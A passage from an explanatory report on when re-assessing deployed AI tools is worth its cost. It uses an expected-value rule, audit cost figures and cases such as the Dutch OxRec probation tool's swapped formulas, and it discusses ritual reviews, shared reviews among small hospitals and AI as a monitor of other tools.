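If the alert's provider released a completely new model, the 80% sensitivity figure would immediately become invalid, but the test of nurses' unaided performance would still apply because it doesn't depend on the model. Reusing the nurses' results could avoid a lot of unnecessary testing.

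Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not account for many very small changes adding up to a large one. It would also fail to detect the change in the hospital's patients unless staff had listed the patient mix as a dependency and somebody was measuring it. Nobody has tested the register in a working organisation. Srivastava applied it to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, and describes the suggested intervals and the table of consequences as illustrations.

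### Cases of repair and withdrawal

Proposals for monitoring far outnumber accounts of what it achieved. Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources that described specific ways to monitor clinical AI, but only nine reported testing or using a method in practice. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) likewise calls working examples of continuing oversight rare. The University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts during the pandemic is one example, though it began with nurses' complaints.

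The Bern hospital made a small change to its alarms after checking clinicians' complaints against the alarm log. Clinicians had reported that alarms often went off just after a patient arrived in intensive care, and Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These alarms were about equally common in patients who later had organ failure and patients who stayed stable, and doctors were already watching new arrivals closely. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors and kept the rest. The pilot lasted less than four months, so it can't show whether the change affected patients' health.

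A more serious case involved OxRec, a tool that Dutch probation services use to estimate the risk that a person will commit another crime. Privacy Web, which reposted a press release from the country's justice inspectorate, reports that they use it about 44,000 times a year. The inspectorate examined OxRec in 2025 and found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since the services began using it. It therefore overestimated the risk for people outside prison and underestimated it for most prisoners. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

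The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, reports the inspectorate's estimate that without the errors, about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category for general reoffending, and about 6% for violent reoffending. If the first figure applied to every use, that would be more than 9,000 cases a year. Probation officers make the final recommendation, and the ministry said nobody can now reconstruct whether the wrong scores changed their advice.

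The probation services corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. They took some time to prepare for the pause because so many staff used the tool every day. They planned to check the whole program and resume using it after making improvements. In the meantime, officers would keep assessing risk with a structured questionnaire and could have a colleague check their work.

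An outside inspectorate found these errors and also found that the services had no clear policy for validating their risk tools. A simple test could have revealed the swap on the first day. Someone could have entered details for an invented prisoner and compared the tool's score with one worked out by hand from the published formula. Monitoring for drift would probably have missed the swap, because the scores were wrong from the beginning. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), researchers had raised separate concerns with the justice ministry in 2020 about OxRec's use of postcodes.

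Dutch police withdrew another tool, which they had used since 2014 to predict whether people might become violent, based on their age, sex and criminal record. NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023) reports doubts about the tool's usefulness and that the police didn't know whether any officers were still using it.

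## Whether repeated re-assessment is worth its cost

The Dutch justice inspectorate found OxRec's swapped formulas because it went looking for problems. An organisation with dozens of AI tools can't examine each one that closely every year, so it has to decide which reviews are worth paying for. The argument for repeated re-assessment has five premises:

1. A tool's fitness depends on the conditions around it. The invented alert's positive predictive value fell from 47% to 25% when fewer patients deteriorated, although the software stayed the same.
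2. Those conditions change, as when a Boston hospital switched to new diagnosis codes in 2015.
3. Ordinary use does not reliably reveal the change. Another Boston hospital's thyroid reminder malfunctioned for about four years before a researcher noticed by chance.
4. Re-assessment can reveal the change at an acceptable cost.
5. Someone will act on the result.

There is fairly strong evidence that an AI tool's performance depends on the conditions in which it is used, that these conditions change, and that staff can miss the effects, although some models stay accurate for years. The cost of re-assessment and the likelihood of acting on the results vary much more between organisations, so a review that one hospital should clearly pay for may be a waste of money at another.

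### A simple rule

A review is worth doing if:

(chance of serious degradation) × (loss) × (chance of detection) × (chance of action) > cost of the review

The chance of serious degradation is the chance that the tool has become much worse since the last review. The loss is the harm that prompt action would prevent, expressed in money. The chance of detection is the chance that the review finds the problem, and the chance of action is the chance that someone then repairs, restricts or withdraws the tool.

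Suppose the invented hospital puts the chance of serious degradation at 10%, the resulting loss at £500,000, the chance of detection at 80% and the chance of action at 50%. A review is worth 0.10 × £500,000 × 0.80 × 0.50, or £20,000. If the chance of action is 90%, it is worth £36,000. If the review costs £30,000, the hospital loses £10,000 on average in the first case and gains £6,000 in the second. It breaks even when the chance of action is 75%, so whether the review is worthwhile depends on whether anyone has the authority to act on it.

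The inputs are guesses, and if a hospital halved its estimate of the chance of degradation, the estimated value of the review would also halve. The hospital can still use the rule to see which guess matters most.

Statisticians have a more exact version of this reasoning, called value-of-information analysis. It uses a tool's net benefit, which counts the patients the tool correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it flags wrongly. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applied it to a model for heart attack patients with a treatment threshold of 2%. The existing evidence favoured using the model over treating everyone, but that choice could have been wrong. Across a year's heart attacks in the United States, the expected cost of this uncertainty was equivalent to missing 400 patients who should have been flagged, or wrongly flagging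 another 19,600. (At a 2% threshold, one correct flag counts for as much as 49 wrong ones.)

No real study removes all uncertainty, so *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the gain from a study of a given size. These methods assume that people will choose whatever the evidence favours. Organisations often don't, so the simple rule includes the chance that they will act on the findings.

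### What a review costs

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed records of an audit's cost. It describes a Stanford audit of two models that predict which patients may die within a year, so that doctors can ask those patients what care they would want. The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time in each of three departments, and the researchers estimated that they could repeat it in about 75 hours. At an assumed £60 an hour, a repeat would cost £4,500.

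Analysis took 48 of the 115 hours. Asking doctors for their judgements of patients and arranging chocolates as a reward took another 48 hours, about five times as long as the doctors spent giving and recording their answers. The audits took eight to ten months to finish, during which a faulty tool can keep doing harm.

The audit found a serious weakness in one of the models, Epic's end-of-life index. Among hospital cancer patients recorded as Hispanic and of "other" race, doctors identified 22 who they thought might well die within a year. The index flagged only two of the 22, and none of the 13 men among them. The numbers are small, and the comparison used doctors' judgements instead of actual deaths.

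Later reviews can be much cheaper than the first. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* gives the costs of testing software that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. Clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, on marking guides for 823 cases. Their time was worth about $92,000, at the roughly $100 an hour that the paper's figures imply. Testing each version of the software against the guides then cost about $3,600 in computing. The software's maker led the study, so the costs may be lower than an outside hospital would face.

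Most of the larger published figures include the cost of running a tool. *FLARE* (2026) estimates that a Canadian health service would spend about 188,000 Canadian dollars a year to build and run its own stroke tool. Just under half of that would pay for an engineer to maintain, retrain and monitor it. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites a cost of $425,000 per tool over five years for a platform with four tools. It also notes that nobody seems to have published a full analysis of costs from first evaluation to safety monitoring. A repeat review can cost a few thousand pounds if staff can easily get the data, but there is too little evidence to say what most organisations would pay.

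### Whether anyone acts on the result

Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which other people have to understand and use. They often fail to do so. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that AI audits rarely hold organisations accountable. American clinics kept acquiring computer-aided detection for mammograms for years after a large study found that it made readings less accurate.

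In some cases, people did act on what re-assessment found. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an AI note-taking system at UW Health, in Wisconsin. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff discovered this through monitoring, redesigned the template and retrained users. At a government hospital in Southeast Asia, a review of an information chatbot found that few people used it and that it duplicated other systems. Fourteen months after launch, managers accepted a recommendation to close it.

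Hospitals that ignore a bad result are unlikely to say so publicly, so these cases can't show how often reviews lead to action. Lu and colleagues surveyed ten people who would help decide whether to use the Stanford models, and all ten said that a model's accuracy would affect their decision. But they said this to the auditors after a presentation of the results, and the survey did not cover what they later did.

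Wang and Wang observe that a dashboard can reveal a problem but can't supply the staff time, the provider's cooperation or the authority needed to fix it. That is a strong reason to name an owner and an action for each threshold in advance. If doing so raised the chance of action from 50% to 90%, the review in the example would be worth £16,000 more. Making detection certain, with the chance of action still at 50%, would add only £5,000.

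### Known changes and reliable tools

A hospital could save money by reviewing its AI tools only after a known change. Many of the best-documented declines in performance had an identifiable cause, such as new diagnosis codes, so a scheduled review with no change to investigate might seem pointless.

People can know about a change without knowing which tools it affects. Staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system knew about the pandemic, but only a routine check revealed that a model predicting patients' deaths had become 7 percentage points worse during that time, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. The lead researcher said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes. Waiting for a change would not have helped with OxRec either, because its formulas were wrong from the start. Most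 reviews should probably follow known changes, with occasional scheduled reviews to find what those miss.

Reliable tools deserve less attention, and the rule allows for this. If good evidence lowers the alert's chance of serious degradation from 10% to 2%, a review with a 90% chance of leading to action is worth £7,200 instead of £36,000, and the analyst would do more good by examining another tool. But the evidence has to come from measurement, because a lack of known failures means little if nobody checked for them.

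Failures of a reliable tool can also become more damaging, because staff may lose the skill to work without it and managers may remove the backup. If these changes raised the loss from £500,000 to £2.5 million, they would cancel out the fall in the chance of degradation, and the review would again be worth £36,000.

Reliability is therefore a good reason to review less often, but not to stop. More frequent reviews also bring diminishing returns. If a fault can begin at any time and every review would find it, it lasts six months on average before a yearly review, three months before a half-yearly one and six weeks before a quarterly one. Going from one review a year to two prevents an average of three months of harm per fault, but adding two more reviews prevents only another six weeks.

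### When reviews become a ritual

Organisations may also carry out every review on time and learn nothing. The accounting scholar Michael Power studied the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. He argued in *The Audit Society* that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work more than the work itself. Staff then produce the records auditors want, and everyone feels reassured. Critics dispute the broader thesis, including Maltby in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Power answers criticisms in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) with a model of how keeping an audit trail shapes an organisation. A hospital can recognise the danger without settling that debate. If its yearly review only confirms that someone signed four quarterly forms, the chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity might be 5%, and the review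 would be worth £2,250 at most.

A ritual review can be worse than none if it makes people less watchful. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated the loss of a British military aircraft whose safety case had missed a fatal fire risk. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, summarised its findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the manufacturers took four years over the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Staff at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, 40% of the risks were still unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave said safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

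Such failures can be hard to prevent even when people know about them. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already criticised railway safety cases for excessive bureaucracy, reliance on outside experts and audits that followed paper trails.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them but making them much shorter. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that people would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft was safe. He also recommended that front-line staff help write them and that the effort be proportionate to the risk. British military aviation still uses safety cases, and its manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod.

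Haddon-Cave wanted this work brought in-house, while Kim and colleagues prefer outside reviewers because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. These recommendations can be reconciled. The Nimrod's manufacturers were outside the air force but were assessing their own aircraft, so they were hardly independent. An AI provider that reviewed its own alert would have the same conflict. The hospital would do better with a reviewer who has no stake in the result but spends time with the nurses who use the alert.

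The hospital can also test the review itself, for example by giving reviewers records from a simulated alert whose sensitivity has fallen to 60%, without telling them. If they report no problem, the real chance of detecting such a drop is much lower than the hospital assumed.

### False alarms and the human comparison

A review can also do harm if it leads a hospital to withdraw a tool that works. Suppose the invented review wrongly reports a serious decline 5% of the time, and that withdrawing a good alert would cost £100,000 in harm and disruption. There is a 90% chance that the alert has not seriously degraded and a 90% chance that the hospital acts on the report. The expected harm is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 × £100,000, or £4,050. This lowers the value of the review from £36,000 to £31,950, which is still slightly more than its £30,000 cost.

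If a mistaken withdrawal cost £1 million, the expected harm would rise to £40,500, and the reviews would do more harm than good even if they were free. The hospital could require a second, independent test before withdrawing the alert. This would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.25%, but also the chance of detection from 80% to 64%. The reviews would then be worth about £26,800, still less than £30,000.

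This is a good reason not to withdraw a tool automatically after a bad result. Checking the data again or restricting the alert on one ward would usually be much less disruptive if the result turned out to be wrong. Even a justified withdrawal creates work. Wang and Wang cite a survey of NHS staff that documented a logistical burden after the removal of an AI tool for chest X-rays, although only 21.4% of those asked replied.

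Defenders of AI can also object that hospitals hold software to a stricter standard than staff. A hospital that follows 109 deteriorating patients to see whether its alert's performance has declined probably never does the same for its nurses or doctors. If it withdraws the alert for catching only 70% of those patients, when nurses alone would have caught 50%, the withdrawal will hurt patients.

The complaint that AI is tested more strictly than people is partly right. A review should compare the tool with what would happen without it, so it should measure unaided staff too. But one reason to test software more strictly is that a faulty update can affect every patient in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, while one nurse's mistakes affect far fewer people and colleagues may notice them. Some human work is also tested regularly. Airline pilots have to pass repeated simulator checks, and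 many health services track how often each doctor finds growths during a colonoscopy. In other work, the double standard may be a better reason to test people more than to test AI less.

### Small organisations

A small hospital may pay as much for a review as a large one but have much less to gain. If it has a tenth of the patients, and therefore a tenth of the loss, a review with a 90% chance of leading to action is worth £3,600 instead of £36,000. Paying £30,000 for it would be a mistake, and the money might do more good spent on nursing.

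Many hospitals may also lack the expertise to re-assess AI tools. The Stanford audit and the four-system study of Epic's sepsis model both measured accuracy on local patients, but large academic centres did most of that work. Scientific American quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, as doubting that even one American health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care, which seems too pessimistic given these two studies.

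Sharing the work would lower the cost to each hospital. If ten small hospitals use the same alert and split the £30,000, each pays £3,000 for a review worth £3,600. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes existing shared programmes in radiology, including Assess-AI, which monitors how algorithms perform in real use. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports proposals for networks of health organisations to divide up evaluations and share the results. Better statistics could also lower the cost. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for tests that need fewer cases with known outcomes.

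A shared review is best at finding faults that affect every hospital, such as those caused by a bad update. It could miss a problem at a single hospital, so each hospital would still need a few simple checks of its own, such as rerunning the tool on stored patient records after every update. A hospital that can't do even those should count that against buying the tool. But if a regulator demanded a full review from every hospital, the hospitals with the fewest staff might lose useful tools.

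### AI as the monitor

AI could greatly reduce most of these costs. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, a marking guide written by AI cost about $0.02, compared with about $29.50 for one written by a clinician. If AI reduced the cost of the hypothetical review from £30,000 to £3,000, the review would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of leading to action, because it would be worth £4,000.

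On the invented wards, AI could also read the charts of all 872 patients who had no alert, instead of a sample of 100, and might find most of the eight missed cases. Insisting on human reviewers for everything could make the review slower and less thorough.

The experts interviewed by Scientific American expected AI monitors to increase costs, because someone would have to supervise both the monitor and the tool it checks. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked, "How many more people are we going to need?" That worry is weaker now that AI can do more of the work, but it still applies to checking the monitor. If the monitor and the tool use the same model or the same incomplete records, they may make the same mistakes. Clinicians should read a random sample of the charts the monitor has judged, including those where it found nothing wrong. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation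 of AI in Health* (2026) also favours combining automated raters with human experts, and warns that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough to monitor generative AI.

A monitor can't measure an outcome that nobody recorded. An AI system could switch off the alert when a threshold is breached, but a person with authority still has to decide in advance whether that is safe and who will watch the patients afterwards.

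### How much review each kind of tool justifies

The rule gives a rough guide to how closely an organisation should review different tools.

| Kind of tool | Example | Review it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap and easy to see | Drafting routine emails | A named owner, and a review after complaints or major changes |
| A person checks each output, but a missed mistake could matter | Drafting clinical notes | A test of each new version and a yearly check of a random sample |
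| Mistakes are serious and hard to see | The invented alert | Monthly checks of inputs, quarterly checks of outcomes, and a full re-assessment after major changes and at least every two years |
| The output strongly influences a decision that is hard or impossible to undo | Criminal sentencing or military targeting | Continuous monitoring, independent reviewers, an approval that expires, and someone who can stop the tool immediately |

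The level of review should depend on how people use a tool. An AI system that drafts emails for staff to approve belongs in the first row, but if the organisation later lets it send the emails itself and issue refunds, it needs closer review from the day it starts doing so.
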